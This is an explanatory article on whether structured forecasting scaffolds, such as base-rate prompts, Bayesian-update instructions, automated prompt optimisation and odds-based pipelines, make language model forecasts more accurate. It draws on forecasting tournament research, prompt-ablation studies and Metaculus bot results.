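# Do structured forecasting scaffolds make language model predictions more accurate?

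## What forecasting scaffolds are and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events by weighing evidence, usually because no statistical model fits the question well. Typical questions are whether a prime minister will leave office before a given date or whether two countries will sign a treaty this year. Researchers began putting such questions to language models in the early 2020s, and companies now sell the resulting forecasts. Developers rarely give a model only the question. They add instructions, connect the model to a search tool, and often write a program that calls it many times to produce one forecast. These additions make up a forecasting scaffold, which some writers call a harness.

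Many scaffolds copy the habits of the most accurate human forecasters. These forecasters start from a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened. They split a hard question into smaller ones and answer those separately (decomposition), and they revise their probability as new evidence arrives (updating).

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models like ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. With a gap that small, it is hard to tell how much of the specialised systems' accuracy comes from the scaffold and how much from the model inside it.

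### Where the routines come from

The habits come mostly from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on political and economic questions. The Good Judgment Project, whose members included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament and ran randomised experiments on its volunteers while competing.

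*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years and 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or none, and to work alone or with others. After the first year, they put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in elite teams. In the second year, the superforecasters' average error score on forecasts from a question's first week was 0.25, compared with 0.46 for untrained people working alone. Scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better. This large gap has several causes, since the researchers had chosen the superforecasters for their past accuracy and then let them share information with each other.

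The training experiment is cleaner. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed it through all four years. The module took less than an hour and was called CHAMPS KNOW from the third year. The CHAMPS half taught people to look for comparison classes (base rates), hunt for the right information, adjust and update, use mathematical models, do post-mortems and choose their questions well. The KNOW half covered politics: who holds power, how institutions behave, what other people think and what wildcards might turn up. Forecasters who took the probability training beat the control group by 10% in the first year, then by 12%, 6% and 7% in the following years.

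It is much less clear which part of the training improved accuracy. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used in each explanation they wrote. "Comparison classes" was the only principle with a statistically significant link to better accuracy. "Adjust and update" had no detectable link, although people who made more forecasts per question did score better in every year. These are all correlations, and forecasters chose when to look for a comparison class, presumably when a good one was easy to find. The acronym has no letter for decomposition. The closest equivalent was a separate scenario module in the first year, which taught decision trees and improved scores by 11%.

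So the people who build scaffolds inherited a package that makes humans roughly a tenth more accurate, and nobody had measured its parts separately.

### Asking for a routine and enforcing one

A scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and program steps that a developer uses to guide how a language model makes forecasts. The most important difference between scaffolds is whether the developer requests a routine in a prompt or enforces it with a program.

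When the scaffold is a prompt, the developer writes an instruction such as "begin with the base rate, then adjust for the specifics", and the model produces its whole answer in a single response. Nothing checks that the base rate influenced the final number, so the model may in effect settle on 30% first and then write down a base rate that fits.

With a program, the developer's code makes a series of separate calls to the model. One call might return only a base rate, which the code stores. Another call receives that number along with the news and has to return a revised number. The model can't skip a step, because the code controls what happens next. But the code can't guarantee the quality of each step. If the model picks a poor comparison class, the program will still pass it along.

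Cassi AI, a forecasting company, runs such a system. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material, and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

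### One question through a simple scaffold

Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and for bots, operates dozens of in-house bots that share one prompt and differ mainly in the model they call. Each of these single-prompt bots searches once, runs a short prompt several times and combines the answers. One question in the spring 2026 tournament was "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?", about whether the US government would have the AI company listed as a security risk on that date.

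The bot's code fetches the question, its background and the exact criteria for a Yes, and gets a summary of recent articles from a news search service. It pastes this and today's date into a prompt that gives the model the role of a professional forecaster at a job interview. The model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and two short scenarios, one ending in No and one in Yes. The prompt includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". The model ends its answer with a probability.

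The code runs this prompt five times, since the model's answer varies somewhat between runs. Suppose the answers are 55%, 62%, 70%, 74% and 85% (invented for illustration). If the code takes the median, the bot submits 70%. The question in fact resolved Yes.

This prompt uses few superforecasting techniques. Its line about the status quo resembles a base rate, but the prompt doesn't require the model to count past cases, split the question into parts or revise an earlier estimate. That makes the bot a useful baseline for judging more elaborate scaffolds.

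Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, describes how a much heavier scaffold from the company FutureSearch forecast whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (extra model instances that each researched part of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 it answered 7%, citing 212 sources. It explained that halving the rate would require beating more than 200 viruses, getting products through trials in time, persuading people to use them against a mild illness, and measuring the result. A rival company's system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody will know how accurate the forecasts were until 2040.

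### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all questions, where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The bot's forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better by doing that.

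The Brier score is proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true belief. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better.

Two variants of the scale cause confusion. The Good Judgment papers use an older version that adds the squared errors for Yes and for No, so scores on yes-or-no questions are doubled and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. Percentage improvements are the same in both versions. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, proposes the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier) × 100%. Higher is better on the index, always forecasting 50% scores 50%, and a Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70%.

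A Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were, because anyone can score close to zero on easy ones, such as whether the sun will rise. Metaculus therefore scores forecasters against each other.

A forecaster's log score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as the average difference between a forecaster's log score and every other forecaster's on the same question, multiplied by 100. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a positive score means the forecaster did better than the average participant.

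The head-to-head score compares two participants. When a question resolves Yes, the score is 100 × ln(*a*/*b*), where *a* and *b* are their probabilities for Yes. If a bot team forecasts 70% and a human team forecasts 60%, the bots score +15.4 when the question resolves Yes and −28.8 when it resolves No.

Logarithmic scores penalize confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if wrong, before Metaculus multiplies by 100. The worst possible Brier score on a question is 1. A scaffold that is usually accurate but occasionally misreads a question can therefore do well on the Brier score and badly on the log score.

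### Odds and Bayes's rule

Updating has an exact arithmetic, and it is easiest in odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 (20 against 80). Bayes's rule then reads:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Suppose an event has a base rate of 20%, and then a report appears that is three times as likely if the event is coming. Multiplying the starting odds of 1:4 by 3 gives odds of 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. A person going by feel might well jump to 60% or 75%.

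Multiplying the odds for each report works only if each report adds new evidence. If two newspapers carry the same leak and a forecaster multiplies by three for both, the odds become 9 to 4 (69%) instead of the correct 3 to 4 (43%).

### Backtests, live tests and ForecastBench

There are two ways to test a forecasting system. A backtest uses questions whose outcomes are already known, and the model is supposed to rely only on information from before a chosen date. A live test uses questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

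A developer can run a backtest on hundreds of questions in an afternoon, change one line of the prompt and run it again. The weakness of backtests is leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model through its training data or search results. A question about whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023 is a fair test only for a model whose training data stops before the end of that year. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, point out that models' stated training cutoff dates may be inaccurate and that later training can add newer knowledge.

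Live tests rule out leaked outcomes but are slow and noisy. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, each question stayed open to bots for an hour and a half, and the season produced 297 scored questions. Even a full season may not show which contestants are better. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that the top ten bots, as a team, trailed a team of professionals by 0.26 head-to-head points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant.

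ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is the main standing live benchmark outside Metaculus. Every two weeks it releases a fresh set of questions, all unresolved. They come in two kinds:

- Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. They are often about one-off events, and each takes a single forecast.
- Dataset questions come from templates that software fills in from regularly updated data. One example asks whether Niger will see at least a tenth more protests by a set date than it did this month. Each can take up to eight forecasts, for dates between a week and ten years away.

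Dataset questions suit a model that can look up a series and compute a base rate. Market questions depend more on judgment, though participants also see the market's price from ten days before the deadline, which helps them a lot. In the first round in 2024, the median forecast of a group of superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best model. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish the scores of several AI systems from those of the superforecasters on its tournament leaderboard, which allows any scaffold. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.

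### Holding everything else fixed

None of these leaderboards directly measures what a scaffold adds, because entries differ in several ways. A fair test holds the model, the questions and the information fixed and changes only the scaffold.

The model's effect on accuracy can easily be much larger than the scaffold's. In spring 2026, the Metaculus bot running GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting averaged 11.3 peer points against the other in-house bots. The same bot at the standard setting, with the same prompt and news service, averaged 4.6. Comparing a scaffold on the newest model with a plain prompt on last year's model therefore provides almost no information about the scaffold's effect.

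The information a model is given can matter even more. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares two runs of ForecastBench's own baseline models on identical questions, one with the market price in the prompt and one without. On market questions, including the price raised the Brier Index by a median of 15.7 points. The models scored 51.5 without the price, barely above what always answering 50% would score, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. A scaffold whose search tool happens to find a market price could therefore score far higher without reasoning any better.

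The scaffold and the plain prompt should be tested on the same questions, so that neither scores better just because it got easier ones. If the scaffold calls the model twenty times, the plain prompt should get a comparable number of tries, because averaging several answers tends to improve accuracy by itself. The cleanest design is an ablation, in which the experimenter removes one part of a working system, leaves everything else unchanged and measures how much accuracy drops.

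## Prompts that ask a model to reason like a superforecaster

The easiest scaffold to add is a sentence in a prompt, which takes a few seconds to write. It is also easy to test, because the experimenter can keep the model and the questions fixed and change only the wording of the prompt.

For a while, nobody systematically tested whether such prompts improved forecasts. Researchers who built forecasting systems in 2024 mostly wrote one or a few prompts each and focused on search, averaging or further training. Their prompts borrowed heavily from Tetlock's work. In one of them, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave the model the role of a superforecaster with a strong record and the goal of minimising the Brier score. They recommended starting from a comparison class, warned against overreacting to news, and listed the ten "commandments" of superforecasting from a book by Tetlock and Dan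 Gardner. The prompt is a decent summary of how skilled people forecast, but it was unclear whether it made a model's forecasts more accurate.

Another 2024 experiment tested a superforecaster prompt in an assistant that helped people make forecasts. Some of the 991 participants had help from GPT-4 Turbo, which was prompted either to advise like a superforecaster or to forecast poorly. Wilson (2026), in *AI Forecasting in 2026*, reports that the assistants improved people's accuracy by 24–28%, and in the main analysis the two versions helped about equally. This is weak evidence about models that forecast alone, since a person can disregard bad advice.

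### Thirty-seven prompts against a plain one

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that made the missing comparison. Many of the routines in the prompts come from tournament research by co-authors Tetlock and Mellers.

Study 1 tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions sampled from a ForecastBench set dated 8 December 2024. The questions resolved that month and no model's training data ran past July 2024, so the answers could not have been in the training data. The models also had no access to search or news. Some questions were about matters people debate, such as whether X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. Others were close to coin flips for anyone without the data, such as whether the weather station at Clermont-Ferrand's airport would be warmer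 on 15 December than on 8 December.

The control prompt asked only for an answer "with a probabilistic estimate expressed between 0% and 100%" in the format "Forecast: X%". Each of the 37 other prompts added to this or reworded it. The base-rate prompt first asked the model, "what is the historical frequency of similar events?", then told it to take "this base rate as your starting point" and adjust for the details of the case.

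The researchers ran each of four models with 38 prompts on all 100 questions and obtained 14,781 of the 15,200 possible forecasts. One prompt, which allowed the model to abstain, accounted for 38% of the missing forecasts.

The researchers subtracted the control prompt's Brier score from each forecast's score on the same question with the same model, so a negative difference means that the extra words improved accuracy. The table gives the results of two analyses of these differences for the prompts closest to superforecaster routines, along with a few others for comparison. The last column gives the forecasts' average distance from 50%, which was 13.4 percentage points for the control prompt.

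| Prompt | What it told the model to do | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change, simpler analysis | Distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in Yes | −0.014 | −0.019 | 15.2 |
| Base rate first | Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016 | 15.9 |
| Chain of thought | Reason step by step | −0.011 | −0.016 | 17.2 |
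| Time decomposition | Estimate each period up to the deadline, then combine | −0.008 | −0.013 | 16.2 |
| Premortem | Imagine it happened, then that it didn't, and explain both | −0.008 | −0.013 | 15.4 |
| Echo | Repeat the question before answering | −0.006 | −0.011 | 13.8 |
| Multiple reference classes | Estimate several base rates and weight them | −0.004 | −0.009 | 13.9 |
| Superforecaster persona (short) | Act as a highly accurate superforecaster | −0.001 | −0.006 | 17.1 |
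| Event decomposition | Estimate key events separately, then combine | +0.007 | +0.002 | 16.7 |
| Fermi estimate | Break the question into parts and estimate each | +0.008 | +0.004 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian reasoning | State a prior, then update on each piece of information | +0.030 | +0.025 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | Write five answers, assess them, pick one | +0.033 | +0.028 | 17.5 |

In the main analysis, the other 25 prompts all had effects between −0.011 and +0.011. They included a staged debate (−0.003), a warning against overconfidence (0.000), a claim that the forecast mattered to the user's career (+0.004) and an instruction to take a deep breath (−0.005). One prompt rewarded exaggeration by promising a $100 tip for a forecast of 0% or 100%, shrinking to nothing at 50%. With this prompt, the models made somewhat bolder forecasts and scored 0.006 worse.

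### The evidence for base rates

The main analysis used a mixed-effects regression to estimate the average difference for each prompt, allowing for some questions and models to produce larger differences than others whatever the prompt. If none of the 37 prompts had any effect, about two would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result when there are many results. Only the Bayesian prompt and the propose-evaluate-select prompt remained significant after the correction, and both made forecasts worse.

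The p-values in the paper for this analysis look too large. The base-rate prompt has a z-ratio (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −2.07, which normally gives p ≈ 0.04. The paper reports 0.253 as the uncorrected value, but that is the value after correcting for 37 tests. It reports 0.774 as the corrected value, so the researchers seem to have applied the correction twice. With a single correction, the base-rate prompt's benefit is still not significant at the 0.05 level, but it is closer than the reported 0.774 implies.

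The simpler analysis gave more favorable results for base rates. It pooled roughly 390 differences for each prompt and tested whether their average was zero. The frequency prompt (−0.019), the base-rate prompt (−0.016) and a prompt that told the model to name a guiding principle first (−0.015) all performed significantly better than the control, even after correction.

This test wrongly treats four models' answers to the same question as independent evidence. Suppose the base-rate prompt lowers all four forecasts on the X bankruptcy question, and X doesn't go bankrupt. All four scores improve because of one event. The differences for the base-rate prompt have a standard deviation of 0.106. If all 390 were independent, the standard error would be 0.0054 and the gain would be three standard errors from zero. If the prompt always changed the four models' scores by the same amount, there would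 be only about 100 independent observations. The standard error would then double, and the gain would be an unremarkable one and a half standard errors from zero. The true standard error is somewhere between these two values.

The simpler analysis also puts nearly every prompt about 0.005 lower than the main analysis does. Even a prompt that only laid out the request under headings, which should not improve forecasts, scored −0.005 in the simpler analysis and 0.000 in the main one. All the prompts are compared with the same control, so if the control scored slightly worse by chance, they would all look better.

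Even if the gain is real, it's hard to attribute it to base rates. "Reason step by step" did exactly as well as "start from the base rate" in both analyses, and repeating the question produced more than half of the gain. The control prompt invited the model to answer with only a number, so the benefit may come from writing something before answering.

Part of the improvement may come from lower forecasts overall. The control prompt's forecasts averaged 45.3%, while those from the frequency and base-rate prompts averaged 42.7% and 42.8%. Forecasting questions tend to resolve No more often than Yes, with around 70% resolving No on Metaculus, so lowering every probability a little usually improves a forecaster's score. If 30% of these 100 questions resolved Yes, lowering every forecast by 2.5 points would improve the Brier score by 0.007 without any better judgment about individual questions.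 If 40% did, it would improve the score by 0.002. A general drift towards No could therefore account for between a fifth and two-thirds of the base-rate prompt's 0.011 improvement.

The effect is still worth taking seriously, because base rates are partly meant to account for the fact that most proposed events don't happen. But a developer could get the same benefit by subtracting a couple of percentage points from every forecast.

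### Why the Bayesian prompt did worse

The Bayesian prompt has the strongest theoretical basis of these prompts. It told the model to start with a prior probability from historical data, update its estimate for each piece of information "using the principle behind Bayes rule", and give the last estimate as its answer.

The Bayesian prompt produced the boldest forecasts of any prompt, 19.9 points from 50% on average, and boldness hurts accuracy a lot when a forecaster knows little. On a question that is a true coin flip for the model, a forecast *d* away from 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.25 + *d*². The *d*² penalty is 0.134² = 0.018 at the control prompt's average distance and 0.199² = 0.040 at the Bayesian prompt's. That difference of 0.022 accounts for most of the gap between their scores. Boldness can't be the whole explanation, though, because chain of thought also pushed forecasts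 well away from 50% (17.2 points) and scored slightly better than the control. The Bayesian prompt must have pushed more forecasts in the wrong direction.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the probabilistic reasoning. The models may also have been unable to follow the instruction properly because they had no access to news. Any "new" information they used came from the same training data that had already shaped their prior, so updating on it counted the same evidence twice.

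The size of the Bayesian prompt's harm is less certain than the main analysis implies. That analysis assumes that every prompt's results vary by the same amount, but the Bayesian prompt's results varied far more than the base-rate prompt's (standard deviations of 0.172 and 0.106), so its z-ratio of 5.4 is probably too high. The prompt is still significantly worse than the control in the simpler analysis, which allows the amount of variation to differ between prompts (corrected p = 0.036).

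The propose-evaluate-select prompt failed because it had the model write five answers and choose the most promising one. Averaging five answers usually improves accuracy, since some of the errors cancel. Choosing one loses that benefit and makes the forecast depend on which argument the model prefers. A similar prompt, which had the model write three answers and settle on the most consistent, also did worse than the control, though not significantly (+0.009).

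### Longer prompts and reasoning models

Scaffolds used in practice have longer prompts than these, so Study 2 tested 18 compound and borrowed prompts on the same 100 questions. It used the same four models plus o1 and o1-mini, early OpenAI reasoning models that write hidden reasoning before they answer.

Ten of the prompts combined instructions that had looked promising in Study 1. The longest human-derived one, "All Human", told the model to start from a base rate, list reasons for and against, imagine the event happening and not happening, work through other scenarios, and say how many of 100 similar cases would end in Yes. It improved the Brier score by 0.009, which was not significant. Adding the instructions from language model research reduced the gain to 0.006.

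These compound prompts had an unfair advantage because the researchers chose ingredients that had done well on these same 100 questions, so any lucky fit should have carried over. Yet combining five human routines did no better than the base-rate instruction alone had done in Study 1. The prompt that joined "start from the base rate" to "reason step by step" gained 0.000, although each instruction had gained 0.011 by itself. This may be partly because the two reasoning models work step by step whatever the prompt. The result is also what you'd expect if the original gains were mostly noise.

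Automatic prompt-writing tools didn't help either. Prompts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's generators gained 0.004 and 0.003, and one from Anthropic's prompt improver lost 0.006. The researchers also tested prompts from earlier forecasting papers, with small changes to the format. The long superforecaster prompt from 2024 gained 0.002. A "scratchpad" prompt from a 2024 system by Halawi and colleagues, which has the model list reasons for No, then reasons for Yes, and weigh them, lost 0.003. None of these differences was significant in either analysis after correction for the number of tests.

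One prompt in Study 2 scored significantly worse than the control in the main analysis, by 0.023. The prompt came from the original ForecastBench paper and had been written by experienced human forecasters. The model had to rephrase the question as a statement, give odds on it as if placing a bet, and invent two or three related statements that would make the first more or less likely if true. The model then gave new odds on the first statement assuming each related statement was true, and finally an all-things-considered answer. In the simpler analysis, the prompt scored 0.016 worse, which was not significant after correction.

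The prompt's likely flaw is that it doesn't have the model estimate how likely a related development is, or how likely the event is without it. Suppose an event has a 20% chance overall, and a development with a 15% chance of happening would raise that to 60%. The event's chance without the development must then be about 13%, since 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 13% ≈ 20%. A model that has only the 20% and 60% figures has no way to combine them, and if it splits the difference, it answers 40% instead of 20%.

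The average forecasts are consistent with this explanation: 50% with this prompt, compared with 45% for the control in Study 1. Under the same assumptions as before, a rise of that size worsens the Brier score by about 0.017 if 30% of the questions resolved Yes, and by 0.007 if 40% did. Human superforecasters may well do the missing steps in their heads.

### What the two studies could have missed

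Schoenegger and colleagues found that no short instruction produced a large gain in forecasting accuracy for the models and questions they tested. They conclude that prompt engineering has little or no effect on accuracy, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

Each prompt's estimate has a standard error of about 0.0055, calculated by dividing the estimate by its z-ratio. After the correction, a third prompt in Study 1 would have needed a measured gain of about 0.016 to count as significant, a 7% improvement on the models' average Brier score of about 0.216. Human forecasters with probability training scored 6% better than untrained forecasters in the training's weakest year, and a prompt that helped models by a similar amount could easily have missed significance. Small gains matter here because the best model in ForecastBench's first round trailed the superforecasters by 0.026.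 Detecting a true gain of 0.005 with reasonable reliability would take nine or ten times as many questions.

The lack of news is probably a bigger limitation than the sample size. In Study 1 the four models' Brier scores ran from 0.208 to 0.227, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the models evidently had very little information about most of these questions. In Study 2, o1 reasoned at length before each answer but scored 0.216, slightly worse than GPT-4o's 0.208. When extra reasoning doesn't help, it is usually because there is too little information to reason about. Telling a model to find a base rate or to update can only change how it uses the information it already has.

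The models also date from 2024, and the best AI forecasters have improved so much since then that Alexander rates them level with top humans. An instruction that confused Llama 3.1 might not confuse a model from late 2026. But a newer model may also look for a base rate unprompted, so the instruction would add less. Study 2 slightly supports the second possibility, since reasoning models gained no more from the prompts than other models did.

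Prompt wording can affect accuracy even when a model is given news articles. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) held the articles constant and found that models forecast worse with a narrative prompt, which presents the question as part of a fictional story. Lu was partly interested in safety, because people use fictional framing to get answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give, and the result suggests that those answers may be less accurate. It also adds to the evidence that a scaffold can easily make forecasts less accurate.

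### A program that writes the prompts

A developer can also let a program search for the best-scoring prompt instead of using human routines. *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (christian and Wilson, 2025) describes an optimiser that Metaculus built, modelled on evolution. It starts from the plain prompt that Metaculus's single-prompt bots use, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes 25 alternatives after some web research. The program runs each one on 112 training questions and keeps the five best. Gemini then uses the reasoning behind their worst forecasts to combine or revise them into another 25. The search stops after 100 prompts, and the top few go on to a separate test set of 230 questions. Unlike the models in Schoenegger's studies, the forecasting models here received a summary of recent news with every question.

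The questions were all still open, so there were no outcomes to score against. Metaculus used the community prediction, the combined forecast of the people on its site, as a stand-in for the truth. If the community's probability is *c* and the bot's is *p*, the bot's expected baseline score is

100 × [*c*(log₂ *p* + 1) + (1 − *c*)(log₂(1 − *p*) + 1)]

A forecast of 50% always scores 0, and the highest score on any question comes from matching the community forecast exactly. Matching it on every question in the test set would have scored 38.8.

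| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt from training | Second-best prompt from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

The 90% confidence intervals on these scores extend 4 to 8 points either side. Only the 18-point gain for GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model, was statistically significant. GPT-4.1 gained about six points, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got slightly worse. The optimiser's best result with GPT-4.1 was about the same as DeepSeek-R1's result with the plain prompt.

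The winning prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on red-teaming and blue-teaming, in which the model attacks a position and then defends it. These prompts also helped GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, two other OpenAI models, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with them than with the plain prompt. If that pattern holds, a prompt tuned for one model may need retuning for another.

Many of the candidate prompts scored clearly below the plain prompt, and did so again on the test questions. Before Schoenegger's paper came out, Wilson noticed that prompts with "Bayesian" in their names tended to be among these weaker prompts. A follow-up that Metaculus published in May 2026 found the same thing. This is a casual observation on a small sample, but it comes from different models, which were given news, and it agrees with Schoenegger's result.

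### The optimised prompt in live tournaments

The follow-up also covered a live test in the fall 2025 tournament, where Metaculus entered GPT-4.1 once with the optimised prompt and once with the plain one. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the optimised version averaged +2.76 points per question and the plain version +4.71, over about 350 questions. The optimised prompt had scored six points higher than the plain one when forecasts were compared with the community prediction, but it scored about two points lower when they were compared with actual outcomes.

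Wilson lists several possible reasons and notes that nobody has tested them. One is that community predictions go stale. Suppose the community prediction is 60% when news makes the event 95% likely. Scored against the community's 60%, a bot that reads the news and answers 95% gets an expected baseline score of −77, while a bot that ignores the news and answers 60% gets about 3. An optimiser that trains on many such questions will favour prompts that make the model as cautious as a slow crowd. More generally, the optimiser learns to match people's opinions, which becomes less useful as bots approach the crowd's accuracy.

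Another possible reason is that the optimiser ran each prompt once per question, while the live bots run theirs five times and combine the answers. Averaging reduces errors that vary from run to run, so the best prompt for a single run may not be the best for five.

In spring 2026 the order seems to have reversed. Metaculus ranked 65 in-house bots, and GPT-4.1 with the optimised prompt came seventh, averaging 6.8 points per question. The plain GPT-4.1 bot did not make the top twelve, so if it was still running, it must have averaged less than 5.9, the twelfth-place score.

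Neither season's results are conclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the optimised bot's spring score runs from 3.1 to 10.6. Comparisons between two bots are somewhat more precise than that range implies because the bots answer the same questions, but a gap of one or two points that changes sign between seasons looks like noise. The best estimate of the gain from wording is about zero for this model. The choice of model had a more visible effect, as the six in-house bots ahead of the optimised GPT-4.1 were all reasoning models with the plain prompt.

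Several bot makers who competed that season also wrote that prompting has diminishing returns. One team reported in *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026* that base rates from good reference classes had "consistently mattered more for us than clever prompting". That team blended the base rates with prediction-market prices and community forecasts, rather than relying on telling a model to think about base rates.

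## Starting from an explicit base rate

Even a carefully worded base-rate prompt can't ensure that the model follows it. For example, the prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper about a forecasting agent trained by reinforcement learning, tells the model to "move from your base rate only as far as the evidence justifies".

A stricter scaffold requires the model to write out how it reaches its forecast. The model first chooses a comparison class, the set of past cases it treats as similar to the present one, and computes a starting probability from that class. It can then change that probability only by listing adjustments, each with a reason and a size.

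Some developers have automated base rate estimation. According to PyPI's *forecasting-tools* page, Metaculus's experimental Base Rate Researcher takes a question such as how often people have successfully sued Apple over patents. It lists candidate cases, removes duplicates, checks each against several criteria and calculates a historical rate. Its makers say it gives decent results about half the time. A hobbyist's bot described on the blog Entropic Thoughts estimates a base rate, combines it with a second one implied by recent events, and then allows only a small adjustment.

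### Choosing the comparison class

Suppose a forecaster early in the Covid pandemic had to estimate the chance of a year with US inflation above 5%. Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, correctly counts 15 such years in the previous 73, which gives a base rate of 21%, and none in the previous 30, which gives 0%.

A base rate of exactly 0% is rarely sensible, and the usual correction is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event happened *k* times in *n* tries, the rule estimates the chance of it happening next time as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The 30-year class then gives 1/32, or 3%, while the 73-year class still gives 21%, seven times as high. Inflation did go above 5%, so a forecast of 3% has a Brier score of 0.94 and a forecast of 21% has 0.62, both much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Neither class contained many years that resembled a global pandemic. Beck, a professional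 forecaster, writes that he also stuck too closely to base rates.

Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem. Beck quotes the logician John Venn, who pointed out in the 19th century that a more specific class fits the case at hand better but soon has too few examples.

On other questions, the choice of reference class matters less. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a set of course notes, estimates the probability, as of November 2021, that Joe Biden would still be president on 1 November 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. Excluding the five that ended earlier in the term than Biden had already reached gives 92%. Death rates for a man of 78 give 85%. The notes recommend either averaging the estimates or using the simplest class available, and a forecaster can average these because they are so close.

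The notes also give a cautionary example from 2016, in which a journalist put Donald Trump in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president". No one in that class had ever won, so the journalist started from a base rate of 0% and raised it to 3% because of Trump's polls. Defining the class that way assumed the conclusion. A language model can easily make the same mistake, and a scaffold that only requires some comparison class won't prevent it.

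For some questions, counting past cases doesn't help. *Multitudinous outside views* gives the example of forecasting Tesla's stock price six months ahead. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, but it was $1,800 when the forecast was made. Option prices were a better starting point, because they reflect how far traders expect a stock to move. The author, a superforecaster, recalls that some other superforecasters built their own models from historical data for asset-price questions, and that reading the probabilities off option prices easily beat those models.

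### How AuditForecast builds a forecast

AuditForecast applies that lesson to a language model. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, designed it to replace what they call narrative aggregation, where a model gathers evidence, discusses it in prose and attaches a probability at the end. Their scaffold has three stages:

1. **Base probability.** The model searches briefly for the current state of affairs and decides whether a standard quantitative model fits the question. If one does, it names the model, looks up the inputs and runs code to compute *p*₀, the chance of a Yes if events follow their expected course. If none fits, it estimates *p*₀ by judgment.
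2. **Situational factors.** The model lists current developments that *p*₀ leaves out. Each needs evidence from the web and a reason why *p*₀ doesn't already cover it (the scope check). Two factors with the same underlying cause have to become one (the independence check).
3. **Odds update.** The model gives each factor a multiplier, above 1 if it favours Yes and below 1 if it favours No, and multiplies the starting odds by all of them.

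Suppose *p*₀ is 20%, which is odds of 0.25. If one factor doubles the odds and another multiplies them by 0.8, the new odds are 0.25 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is a probability of 0.4/1.4, or 29%. Working in odds keeps the probability between 0 and 1. Doubling the odds raises 20% to 33% and 90% to 95%, whereas adding 13 points to 90% would give 103%.

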